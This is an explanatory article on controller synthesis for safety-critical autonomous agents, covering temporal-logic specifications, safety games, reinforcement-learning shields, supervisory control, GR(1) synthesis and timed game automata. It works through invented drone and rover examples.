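# Controller Synthesis for Safety-Critical Planning in Autonomous Agents

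## What is a controller for a planner, and what does it mean to synthesise one?

Controller synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a model of a system and a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. In an autonomous agent, such as a delivery drone, a driverless car or a program that acts for someone on the web, the controller sits between the planner and the world and permits only behaviour that meets the requirements. The method of construction guarantees this, but only to the extent that the model matches the world.

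A planner is the component that chooses a course of action to reach a goal. It may be a search algorithm, a policy learned by trial and error, or a language model. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, describe planning as choosing and organising actions. They separate it from acting, where the agent still has to decide how to do each task as circumstances change. The controller is part of acting. It decides which actions the agent may execute, or when, based on what has happened so far. Orlandini, Suriano and colleagues (2013), in *Controller synthesis for safety critical planning*, synthesised such controllers for plans in a space domain, where robust execution is crucial. The environment is everything the agent does not decide, such as the weather, how long a task takes, and what other agents do.

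An invented drone illustrates the division. It inspects a site away from its base, and its battery holds 5 units of charge. At base it can wait or recharge fully. A flight in either direction uses 1 unit in calm air and 2 in a headwind, and the drone finds out which only by flying. At the site it can take a photo, which uses 1 unit, or fly back. The drone is lost if a flight or photo needs more charge than is left, but arriving at base with 0 is safe. A round trip with one photo therefore uses 3 to 5 units, so a drone that makes this trip on a full battery always gets home.

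The drone controls when it flies, photographs and recharges, but not the wind, which it can detect only through its remaining charge. Models for synthesis can make this distinction explicit. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) divides the basic true-or-false statements about a system into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls.

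According to *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024), a fixed list of actions is enough only if each action has exactly one possible result. Once an action can have several results, the agent needs feedback, a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed. These results may represent an imprecise motor, passengers who wander through a robot's workspace, or a place whose properties the robot discovers only on arrival. Suppose the drone's operator wants two photos. After a calm flight out and one photo, 3 units remain, so the drone can take another and still get home against the wind. After a headwind, 2 remain and it must turn back. A fixed list must either leave out the second photo or risk the drone not getting home after a headwind.

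### Writing the requirements down

A specification is a set of requirements in a form that a machine can check. A safety requirement is a requirement that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines safety requirements using traces, the sequences of events that a system can produce. Any trace that breaks a safety requirement has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. The paper's examples include a water tank whose level must never fall below 1 litre and a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Checking the valve rule requires memory, because the valve's state as it closes doesn't show how long it was open.

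A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, and no finite wait can prove that it has been violated. The distinction between safety and liveness does not always match everyday usage. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) classify "reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety requirement, because a violation is clear as soon as time runs out. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness requirement.

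Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is one of the most widely used languages for such rules. It starts from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the drone is at base", and adds operators for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build the language on "next" and "until". The formula a U b, read "a until b", holds at step i if b holds at some step j ≥ i and a holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j. "Eventually b", written F b, is shorthand for true U b. "Always a", written G a, is shorthand for ¬F ¬a: there is no step, now or later, at which a fails. Three rules for the drone then look like this:

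- The drone is never lost: G ¬lost
- The drone photographs the site at some point: F photo
- The drone stays at base until its battery is full: base U full

The rule with "until" is slightly stronger than its English version. It requires the battery to become full at some point, so a drone that waits at base forever beside a broken charger violates it. The position of a negation also matters. G ¬lost means that the drone is never lost, while ¬G lost means only that there is at least one step at which it is not lost, so a drone that gets lost after its first step still satisfies ¬G lost. The two are easy to confuse. Tumova and colleagues, for example, write ¬G epoxy to tell a surveying robot to keep off an epoxy floor, but by their own definitions a robot satisfies that formula if it is off the floor for a single step.

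If G ¬lost is the only requirement, the drone can satisfy it by staying at base for ever and never taking a photo. The usual remedy is to add a goal to the prohibition. Yin and colleagues write this "reach-avoid" task as F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad, where ∧ means "and". For the drone, it becomes F photo ∧ G ¬lost.

Adding a goal can make the specification depend on conditions the controller can't control. Suppose the drone has a battery of 4 units instead of 5 and every flight meets a headwind. It arrives at the site with 2 units, and if it takes a photo it cannot get home. It can turn back, recharge and try again, but it may do so forever, so no controller can guarantee both the photo and the drone's safe return. A controller can guarantee both if we assume that some outward flight will meet calm air as long as the drone keeps trying. The drone then takes the photo after a calm flight out and turns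 back after any other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues include an assumption of this kind in the formula. Their robot must visit one region repeatedly and go to another whenever it receives a signal to park, but only if the signal is absent infinitely often.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a controller that does less. It only keeps the agent out of states from which it could no longer reach its goal, such as running out of battery before the destination. Whether the agent then reaches the goal depends on the planner. The agent will eventually explore enough to get there if the planner occasionally picks a random action, but not if the planner always keeps it at base.

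### Verification, alarms and training

Verification checks a finished design and returns either yes or a counterexample, which is an execution that breaks the rules. Given the plan "fly out, take two photos, fly back", a verifier would return the case of a headwind in both directions. Synthesis starts before the design choices are made and, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain, produces either a strategy that ensures the specification in all executions or evidence that no such strategy exists. A winning strategy is one that meets the specification whatever the environment does. For the drone with two photos to take, it would include the rule that the drone may take a photo only if at least 2 units remain afterwards.

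Evidence that no strategy exists can expose a fault in the requirements. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found such a fault in Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and forbid crossing a solid double white line. A car cannot pass a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane and obey both rules. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof. Tumova and colleagues point out that the model may be too conservative, or that the synthesis method may not be guaranteed to find a solution when one exists.

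A monitor that only raises an alarm leaves the agent free to act, and for some hazards the alarm comes too late. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before any detector could register an abnormal condition. The drone has the same problem when it is at the site with 1 unit left. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but no action will bring it home in a headwind. A controller has to rule out the steps that lead to such states, which means working backwards from the losses.

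Another approach is to train the planner to avoid unsafe actions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, designers can penalise unsafe actions or add a second cost that the agent must keep low. Könighofer and colleagues object that a penalty gives no guarantee, even after the agent has stopped exploring and acts on what it has learned. They trained agents to deliver packages on a grid while a second aircraft got in the way, with a negative reward for collisions. They built the controller on the assumption that this aircraft was actively trying to collide. With the controller, the agent never violated the safety requirement in five runs in a small simulated world, as the construction should ensure when the model covers everything that can happen. The agent trained without the controller is more informative. It earned a similar reward and eventually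 learned to avoid collisions, but only after having the collisions that the penalty was meant to prevent.

### Where the controller acts

A controller can narrow the choices before the planner decides, check the finished plan, or intercept each action before the agent executes it. A controller that works action by action is usually called a shield. It is synthesised to let the planner's safe actions through and block or replace the others. Könighofer and colleagues relate shields to supervisory control theory, an older field that studies how a high-level controller can disable some actions of a lower-level one.

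Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define a pre-shield as a function from the current state to a set of allowed actions. The planner can choose only from that set. Their software does the heavy computation once, before training, by calculating the risk of every action in every state of the model. At each later step it only looks up the stored values. The planner must be able to accept a restricted set of actions, which some learning algorithms can do and others cannot without considerable work.

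A post-shield acts after the planner has chosen an action. In Pranger and Könighofer's definition, it receives the state and the chosen action, passes the action on if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes one from a fallback rule. The substitute might be braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the planner rates highest. If the drone is at the site with 2 units and the planner chooses to take another photo, a post-shield sends "fly back" to the motors instead, whereas a pre-shield would have offered the planner only "fly back". Post-shields are easier to attach because they only overwrite unsafe actions, but a learning agent may then credit a reward to an action it never executed, unless the designer ties the reward to the substitute.

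In experiments reported in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt et al., 2023), agents with a pre-shield outperformed agents with a post-shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a pre-shielded agent learns a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits, whereas a post-shield may have to keep correcting a strategy that was unsafe from the start. However, the pre-shields were present during training and the post-shields were added afterwards, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a shield's position from the effect of when it was introduced. A post-shield present from the start of training might do better.

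Checking complete plans suits an agent that plans first and acts later. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) studies planners that use a simplified model, leaving out details of the machine that will carry out the plan. The planner needs to find only one plan that reaches the goal, but that plan must be safe in every way the machine could execute it. In the paper's small example, an industrial process needs two work steps. After each step, a component is hot and takes 10 time units to cool by itself, which the planner's model omits. If the plan starts the next step after 1 time unit, the machine cannot carry out the plan. If it waits 11 units, the process can overrun its deadline of 50 and the machine can enter a bad state. An explicit cooldown action takes only 2 units, which leaves room for a plan that respects both limits.

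Panjkovic and colleagues find such plans by having a planner propose candidates and a verification engine check them. Verification alone would stop there, but their method returns each conflict to the planner as a sequence of events to avoid in its next proposal. The resulting plan still fixes the start and duration of every action, so a drone following it would have to skip its second photo even after a calm flight out. A controller that acts during execution can observe the remaining charge and use it to decide whether to take the photo.

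A controller ought to forbid no more than safety requires. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a paper on shields for systems with clocks, formally requires a shield to provide all safe outputs and no unsafe ones. A controller is permissive if it leaves the planner many choices, and the most permissive one forbids nothing that it could safely allow. A controller that always kept the drone on the ground would provide only safe outputs, but it would fail to provide all of them, because it would forbid a flight that a full battery makes safe in any wind.

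## How is a controller computed that can never be forced into an unsafe state?

For a model with finitely many states, an algorithm can start from the unsafe states and work backwards, discarding every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding them. This problem can be described as a safety game between the controller and the environment. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) set the game up in turns. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states that this action can lead to. The controller wins if the system never leaves the safe states. For a drone, for example, treating the wind as an opponent covers every possible sequence of winds without estimating how likely any of them is.

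### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Write T(s, a) for the set of states that can follow when the controller takes action a in state s. The controllable predecessor of a set X contains the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state is in X:

CPre(X) = { s : some action a has T(s, a) ⊆ X }

The definition uses "some" because the controller can choose its action, and ⊆ ("is contained in") because the controller cannot control the result. An action with three possible results does not qualify if only two of them are in X.

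The algorithm begins with X₀, the set of all safe states, and repeats one step:

Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ ∩ CPre(Xᵢ)

Each round keeps only the states that are in both sets, so it removes those from which every action can lead out of the remaining set. When a round removes nothing, the algorithm has reached a fixed point and stops. The remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy. A finite set can shrink only finitely many times, so the algorithm always stops on a finite model. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) extends the same iteration to systems with infinitely many states, where it may never stop.

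The drone from the previous section has 12 states: at base with 0 to 5 units of charge, at the site with 0 to 4, and lost. The algorithm starts with the 11 states other than "lost".

- Round one removes "at the site with 0 units", because a photo and a flight both need charge that the drone doesn't have. "At the site with 1 unit" survives this round, since a photo leads to "at the site with 0 units", which was still in the set when the round began.
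- Round two removes "at the site with 1 unit". A photo now leads to a state that is no longer in the set, and a flight home may meet a headwind.
- Round three removes nothing. With 2 units at the site the drone can fly home in any wind, and at base it can always wait.

Nine states remain. The controller then allows an action only if all its possible results are among those nine:

| Place | Charge | Allowed actions |
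|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 to 3 | wait, recharge |
| Base | 4 or 5 | wait, recharge, fly out |
| Site | 2 | fly back |
| Site | 3 or 4 | take a photo, fly back |

The drone therefore can't leave base with fewer than 4 units, because with 3, a headwind would put it at the site with 1 unit. "At base with 3 units" is still a winning state, because flying is the only dangerous action there. The controller also forbids taking a photo at the site when 2 units are left.

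The controller can stay safe forever from any state that the algorithm keeps, because each of these states has an action whose possible results are all kept too. In a state removed in round n, every action has a possible result that is unsafe or was removed in an earlier round. An unlucky series of results can therefore lead to an unsafe state within n steps, whatever the controller does. If the algorithm removes the starting state, no controller can guarantee safety in this model.

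Which states are safe depends on who moves first. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the environment moves first and the controller sees its move before choosing an action. The drone, however, has to commit to a flight before it can measure the wind. With a reliable wind gauge, it could leave base with 3 units in calm air, because it would arrive with 2, enough to get home in any wind.

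Cano and colleagues describe a procedure that is faster than rechecking every state in every round. It keeps a list of losing states. For each one, it removes the actions that could lead there, then adds any state left with no actions to the list. It never removes the same action from the same state twice. According to *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023), safety games can be solved in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model.

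### Why safety has a most permissive controller

The drone's table is the most permissive controller for its safety requirement. Each action it leaves out could lead to a state from which the environment can force a loss, so no winning strategy could include it.

Another way to see this is to pool safe controllers. Suppose one controller always takes a photo when the drone is at the site with 3 units left, and another always flies back. A controller that allows both actions is also safe, because either action leaves the drone in the winning region, where a safe next action exists no matter how the drone got there. Pooling the choices of every safe controller gives a safe controller at least as permissive as each of them.

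Pooling fails for liveness requirements, such as the requirement that the drone eventually takes off. The drone may wait any finite number of steps before taking off, but a controller that allows every finite wait has to allow "wait" at every step, and then the drone can wait forever. A controller therefore has to forbid waiting at some step. However late that step is, another controller could set a later limit and allow more behaviours, so there is no most permissive controller. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) explains the same problem with a small state machine. The ideal controller would have to disable an event "eventually", but a controller decides from a finite past, which can never show that "eventually" has come.

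A deadline solves the problem by turning the liveness requirement into a safety requirement. If the requirement is "take off within ten steps", the most permissive controller lets the agent wait until only the last permitted step is left. A designer who doesn't want a deadline can settle for a weaker form of permissiveness. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) describes earlier work on parity games, in which the states that recur infinitely often decide the winner. In that work, a permissive strategy includes the behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy, but not of every winning strategy. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) instead score each strategy by the average number or weight of the transitions it blocks, and look for the lowest score. Using weights means the designer has to decide how bad it is to forbid one action compared with another,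 which the safety game doesn't require.

### Supervisory control

Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control, a theory of most permissive controllers, in the 1980s. Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues (2016), in *Directed Controller Synthesis of Discrete Event Systems*, credit them with founding the field of controller synthesis for systems driven by separate events. In supervisory control, the plant is the uncontrolled system and the supervisor is the controller. The supervisor can disable controllable events but can only observe uncontrollable ones. For the drone, leaving base is controllable, while arriving after a headwind is uncontrollable.

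A requirement in this theory is a language, meaning a set of event sequences. A language is controllable if, whenever the plant can produce an uncontrollable event at some point in one of its sequences, the sequence up to and including that event is also in the language. Suppose a designer wants to permit "leave base with 3 units, arrive with 2" and exclude "leave base with 3 units, arrive with 1". No supervisor can do this, because it can't disable the headwind. It has to prevent the departure with 3 units instead.

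The union of two controllable languages is also controllable. Every requirement therefore contains a largest controllable sublanguage, and a supervisor that enforces this sublanguage restricts the plant no more than necessary. This is the same pooling argument, applied to sequences instead of states.

Supervisors usually also have to meet a progress requirement. A supervisor is nonblocking if the system can always still reach a goal. Yin and colleagues write this as AG EF Goal, which means that at every point on every path, some path leads to the goal. This requirement is weaker than liveness, since a drone that waits at base forever can satisfy it, but it is compatible with a most permissive controller. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines maximal permissiveness for supervisors that are safe, controllable and nonblocking.

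Computer scientists developed game-based synthesis separately, starting from logic and circuit design. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) cites results that translate problems between the two traditions. It also warns that one such translation yields a supervisor that enables at most one controllable event in each state. Such a supervisor is correct but leaves a planner almost no choices.

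### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues used a safety game to build a controller, called a shield, around a learning agent. Each state of the game combines the states of two small state machines. One tracks whether the agent has kept to the specification. The other is an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do but ignores whatever is irrelevant to safety. The algorithm computes the winning region, and the shield treats an action as safe if it leads to a state in that region. A pre-shield offers the agent all the safe actions, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

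The computation is worth doing because it can find limits that the specification doesn't state, as their water tank example shows. The tank holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether or not the valve is open. The combined game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rule that an open valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises from 93 litres to 99.

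Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The proof takes the abstraction as given. If the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield's guarantee no longer holds. A coarse abstraction can also cause the shield to block actions that are harmless in the real environment.

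The experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Synthesis took at most 2 seconds in every case where Alshiekh and colleagues report a time. The car's shield needed little computation because its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while a car trained without a shield was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score, but it took the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would have to measure them.

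In most of the tests the shielded agents also learned faster, perhaps partly for a reason unrelated to safety. In the grid worlds, the agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. When the shield rejected an action, the agent learned about several actions in a single step, up to four with a list of three. In the larger grid, only the agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path, and the others settled on a worse one.

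A shield based on a safety game rules out every action that could contribute to a loss, however improbable. Shields for models with known probabilities can instead accept a small risk, and setting that risk to zero makes them as strict as the game-based shield. Pranger and Könighofer set the risk to zero for an agent that must not be caught by an opponent. Because the shield assumes the opponent's worst behaviour, the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to evade the opponent by trial and error.

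### The price of richer specifications

Solving a safety game takes little computation relative to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous. One cause of this size is requirements that depend on the past. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked and in danger if it is moving fast, so its position alone is not enough to tell whether it is safe. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and further rates of change, which they compute from successive positions. Speed depends on two positions, acceleration on three, and a limit of order k on k + 1. They prove that a shield for a limit of order k may need to remember k past states. For S states and A actions, the worst-case time of their direct method grows in proportion to S^(k+1) · A.

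Solving one level at a time reduces the computation, because each level passes on only the cases it has not ruled out. If a car is already going too fast to avoid the wall, there is no need to examine its acceleration. On a small grid with five limits, the standard construction took 52.8 seconds and 4.7 gigabytes of memory, while the level-by-level method computed the same shield in 2.5 seconds with 0.13 gigabytes. The gain depends on the early levels ruling out cases. In two of the benchmarks where they ruled out few or none, the level-by-level method was slightly slower than the direct one, and in a larger benchmark where they ruled out none, no method finished within the 60-second limit.

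Synthesis from full linear temporal logic takes far more computation. It has to turn the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads events and tracks what the formula still requires. For a formula of length n, this automaton may need about 2ⁿ states. Some of its moves depend on guesses about the future, which a controller can't make, and removing those guesses can add a second exponential. The worst-case running time is therefore doubly exponential in n. For n = 10, 2ⁿ is about a thousand, and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

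A restricted form of specification avoids this blow-up. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, base their algorithm on a class of games known as GR(1), for "general reactivity of rank 1", whose winning condition has this form:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p means that p holds infinitely often. If the environment keeps satisfying each assumption p, the controller must keep achieving each goal q. Specifications can also include starting conditions and safety requirements for both the environment and the controller. Eikeland (2024), in *Agent-centric temporal logic planning for autonomous vehicles*, calls this form relatively restrictive but supposedly rich enough to specify many controllers well.

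The algorithm for GR(1) nests three fixed-point computations. The outermost one shrinks a set of states from which the controller can repeatedly reach all the goals in turn. The middle one grows outwards from each goal, adding states from which the controller can get closer to it. The innermost one adds states where the controller can stay safe for as long as one of the environment's assumptions fails. All three use the controllable predecessor, which the algorithm computes only a quadratic number of times, according to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025).

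Because the formula is an implication, a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption false. Suppose the specification is that if the drone has a calm outward flight infinitely often, it must take a photo infinitely often. A drone that never leaves base never has a calm flight, so it meets the specification even if it never takes a photo. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* adds the condition that the controller must never prevent the plant from fulfilling its assumption again in the future. Under this condition, the controller can't keep the drone grounded for good.

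GR(1) limits the computation needed to handle the formula, but not the model. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010) gives a time bound proportional to m · n · 2^(d+x+y), where m and n count the parts of the specification, x and y are the numbers of true-or-false variables on the two sides, and d is the number of extra variables that track the specification. Each additional variable doubles the bound. Eikeland describes this growth, known as the state explosion problem, for self-driving cars. A conventional model uses one variable per square of the road to record whether an obstacle is there, so 100 squares give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

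How a designer encodes the problem can matter as much as its size. A standard benchmark is the arbiter for AMBA AHB, a communication bus used on chips. The arbiter decides which of several connected devices, called "masters", may use the bus. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) points out that adding a master hardly changes the arbiter and makes handwritten versions only slightly larger, yet synthesis time and the size of the synthesised arbiter rose steeply with each master. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) reports that storing the master's identity as a whole number and simplifying one group of variables cut synthesis time by a factor of about 100. Synthesis for 16 masters then took around 5 minutes and used less than 1 gigabyte of memory. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* instead synthesised a component that works for any number of masters. This component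 has 14 states and took about an hour to synthesise.

### Searching only part of the model

Most large models consist of many small components, and the number of states explodes when these are combined. Compositional synthesis avoids building the whole combination by computing a controller for each component so that the controllers together meet the requirement. Ciolek and colleagues note that this works for simple goals such as safety, but that for richer goals nobody can guarantee that the separate controllers will work together.

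Directed controller synthesis borrows from route planning. It builds the combined model step by step, using an estimate of the distance to the goal to decide which state to examine next. The controller needs only one successful action when it has a choice, but every result the environment can choose must lead to the goal. The search therefore tries the environment's least promising result first, because that may reveal a failure early.

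Ciolek and colleagues tested directed search on a production line where machines take work pieces from one buffer and later place them in the next. The controller decides only when a machine takes a piece. It must prevent machines from taking from an empty buffer or adding to a full one, and it must get a piece to the final test station. The researchers compared directed search with Supremica, a compositional tool, and MBP, which represents the complete model in compressed form, using a time limit of 30 minutes.

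| Machines | Pieces per machine | Buffer capacity | States | Directed search | MBP | Supremica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 28 million | 0.06 s | 264 s | 163 s |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 million | 0.21 s | 38 s | timed out |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 59 million | 0.03 s | 1.2 s | 0.17 s |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 670 million | 0.22 s | timed out | timed out |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a model is to solve. Supremica solved a model with 59 million states in a fraction of a second but failed on one with 10 million, apparently because larger buffers were harder for it than busier machines. The largest model that directed search solved had about 10²⁷³⁵ states. The search took just under half an hour and produced a controller with 2,503 states.

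These times come from a single family of problems. In the worst case, directed search examines every state and is slower than the ordinary method. Ciolek and colleagues also point out that finding the most permissive controller requires exploring the complete state space, whereas their search stops at the first controller that works. On the production line, that controller moves pieces along in a nearly fixed sequence and leaves out the option of processing several at once. This is enough for an engineer who needs one correct controller, but a shield has to leave choices to a planner, and this controller leaves very few.

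*Guess and then Check*, by Gu, Moezkarimi and Sirjani, also begins with a selective search. It guesses a controller by trying every controller action against only the environment reactions that seem most harmful, then tests that controller against every reaction. Where the test fails, it returns to guessing. In small models of two robots in a factory, it examined far fewer states than the models contain. The experiment used random simulation in place of the planned learning component, so it is weak evidence of how well the full method would work.

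Eikeland shrinks the model to the area immediately around the car, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the road and a single synthesis before the journey is enough. An established alternative for vehicles plans only a limited distance ahead and synthesises a new controller whenever the vehicle nears the end of that stretch, which requires reliable synthesis while driving. But Eikeland's small model gives the controller little information beyond the nearest obstacles and the direction of its target. The controller adapted well to unexpected changes in the map, but it got stuck in some situations and broke common traffic norms in others.

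## How is a flexible timed plan carried out safely when durations are uncertain?

The games in the previous section move in steps that have no duration, but many agents have to meet requirements stated in seconds, using actions whose duration they can't predict. A planetary rover can only estimate when a drive will end, yet it may have to transmit its data before an orbiter passes out of view. A planner can allow for this by giving intervals instead of exact times. During execution, a controller has to choose the exact times without knowing how long the remaining actions will take.

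### Plans made of timelines

*Controller Synthesis for Timeline-based Games* (Acampora, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) traces timeline-based planning to the scheduling of scientific work for the Hubble space telescope. Mission planners later used it for the Rosetta probe. The planner describes each part of the system with a state variable, which has one value at a time. A timeline is the sequence of values the variable takes over the mission.

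A state variable consists of a finite set of values V, a function T that lists which values may follow each value, and a function D that gives the shortest and longest time each value may last. In *Using Validation and Verification Techniques for Robust Plan Execution*, Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta model a rover from a European Space Agency project this way. The state variable for the rover's base has the values "at a location" and "going to a location", and "going" lasts between 10 and 30 seconds. Three more state variables describe the camera, the pan-tilt unit that aims it, and the radio. The planner decides the values of these four variables but can only observe the fifth, which records whether the orbiter is visible.

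The rover therefore faces two kinds of uncertainty, from components that the environment controls entirely and from tasks that the rover can start when it chooses but whose end time it can't control. Orlandini (2015) later defined the two separately in *An executable semantics of flexible plans in terms of timed game automata*.

Synchronisation rules connect values on different timelines. The rover has five operating rules:

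- While the rover moves, the pan-tilt unit must be in its safe position, with pan and tilt at zero.
- The rover may take a picture only while it stands still at a requested location with the camera pointing in the requested direction.
- After taking a picture, the rover must transmit it.
- While transmitting, the rover must stand still.
- While the rover transmits, the orbiter must be visible.

A flexible plan fixes the order of values on each timeline but gives only a lower and upper bound for the time of each change. It therefore represents a set of possible executions, and some choices of time within the bounds can still lead to a broken rule later.

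### Acting on what has already happened

Suppose that an orbiter is visible from second 100 to second 130. The rover has to drive to a new location, which takes 10 to 30 seconds, and transmit from there, which takes 10 to 20 seconds. In the worst case the two tasks take 50 seconds, so a plan that guarantees the transmission must start the drive by second 80. A planner that used average durations, 20 and 15 seconds, would allow a start as late as second 95. If the two durations are independent and evenly spread over their ranges, starting at second 95 fails half the time. At worst, the transmission would end 15 seconds after the orbiter goes out of view.

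The rover must also decide when to start transmitting. It has to wait until second 100 for the orbiter, and it can't start after second 110 because the transmission may take 20 seconds. If the rover leaves at second 80, it arrives between seconds 90 and 110. How much the controller needs to know then depends on how long the rover may stand idle before it transmits:

| Longest idle time allowed | What guarantees the transmission |
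|---|---|
| 20 seconds or more | A fixed timetable: leave at 80, transmit at 110 |
| At least 10 but under 20 seconds | Leave at 80, then transmit on arrival or at 100, whichever is later |
| Under 10 seconds | Nothing, unless the rover knows before leaving how long the drive will take |

A fixed timetable has to allow for the slowest drive, so after the fastest drive the rover stands idle for 20 seconds. A controller that reacts to the arrival can cut this wait to 10 seconds. If the wait must be shorter than 10 seconds, a rover that leaves at second 80 may arrive too early, and one that leaves later may arrive too late. If the length of the drive were known in advance, the rover could arrive at exactly second 100.

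A plan is dynamically controllable if the agent can carry it out by reacting only to durations it has already observed. The plans in the first two rows are dynamically controllable and the one in the last row isn't, even though a suitable timetable exists for every possible drive. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans*, define the property by comparing possible futures. A projection p fixes the time of every event that the agent doesn't control. An execution strategy S gives a time S(p, x) for each event x that the agent does control, and these times must satisfy every duration limit and synchronisation rule. Write H(p, x) for the times of all uncontrolled events that come before x. The plan is dynamically controllable if some strategy meets these conditions in every projection and, for any two projections p and q, also satisfies:

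H(p, x) = H(q, x) ⇒ S(p, x) = S(q, x)

If two possible futures look the same to the agent up to a given action, it must take that action at the same time in both. For example, a rover can't tell before departure whether a drive will take 12 or 28 seconds, so it must leave at the same time in either case.

### Timed game automata

A timed game automaton is a state machine with clocks in which the controller chooses some moves and the environment chooses the others. All clocks run at the same rate. A move can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the move happens, and it can reset clocks to zero. A discrete state, called a location, can have an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay there.

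The model of the rover's base needs only two locations, "going" and "at", and one clock. In "going", the invariant requires the clock to be at most 30. The environment controls the move from "going" to "at", which has the guard "clock at least 10" and resets the clock, so the environment can end the drive at any moment from 10 to 30 seconds after it began. The controller controls the move back to "going".

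Clocks take real values, so even this small machine has infinitely many states. The backward computation from the previous section therefore needs a way to group them. *Planning Robust Temporal Plans* (Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues) cites Alur and Dill's result that the clock values fall into finitely many classes that behave alike. According to *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), Asarin, Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis used timed games to show that an algorithm can decide whether a controller can win, for both safety and reachability. The paper also lists reachability, where the controller must reach a goal, as EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

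UPPAAL-TIGA, a tool for solving timed games, is designed to avoid examining the whole model. As Abdeddaïm and colleagues describe, it searches forward from the starting state until it finds a run that reaches the goal. It then works backwards through the explored states to find those from which the controller can force a win. If the starting state isn't among them, the forward search resumes.

### From a plan to a controller

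Cesta and colleagues first used UPPAAL-TIGA to check flexible plans. Orlandini, Finzi and Cesta then used the winning strategy that such a check produces as the controller. The method has five steps:

1. Each timeline in the plan becomes an automaton with one location for each planned interval and a final goal location. Its clock measures mission time and never resets. The guards and invariants contain the plan's lower and upper bounds.
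2. Each state variable becomes an automaton with one location for each value. Its clock resets at every change and enforces the allowed durations. It shares labels with the matching plan automaton, so the two change value together.
3. An extra automaton, the observer, has two locations, "OK" and "error". It can move to "error" when a value differs from the planned one or when the system breaks a synchronisation rule, and it can never return. These moves belong to the environment, so the controller cannot win by declining to register an error.
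4. UPPAAL-TIGA searches for a strategy that satisfies A[Safe U Goal]. Here "Safe" means that the observer is in "OK", "Goal" means that every plan automaton has reached its goal location, and A means "on every path". The until operator U is the one from temporal logic.
5. Each partial execution of the plan corresponds to exactly one run of the automata. The controller looks up that run in the winning strategy, which prescribes either an action or waiting.

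For the invented rover, two consecutive entries of such a strategy would be "at the new location, while mission time is below 100, wait" and "from 100 to 110, start transmitting". If the plan started the drive at second 95, UPPAAL-TIGA would find no winning strategy and would instead return a strategy for the environment that makes the plan fail, such as a drive of 30 seconds.

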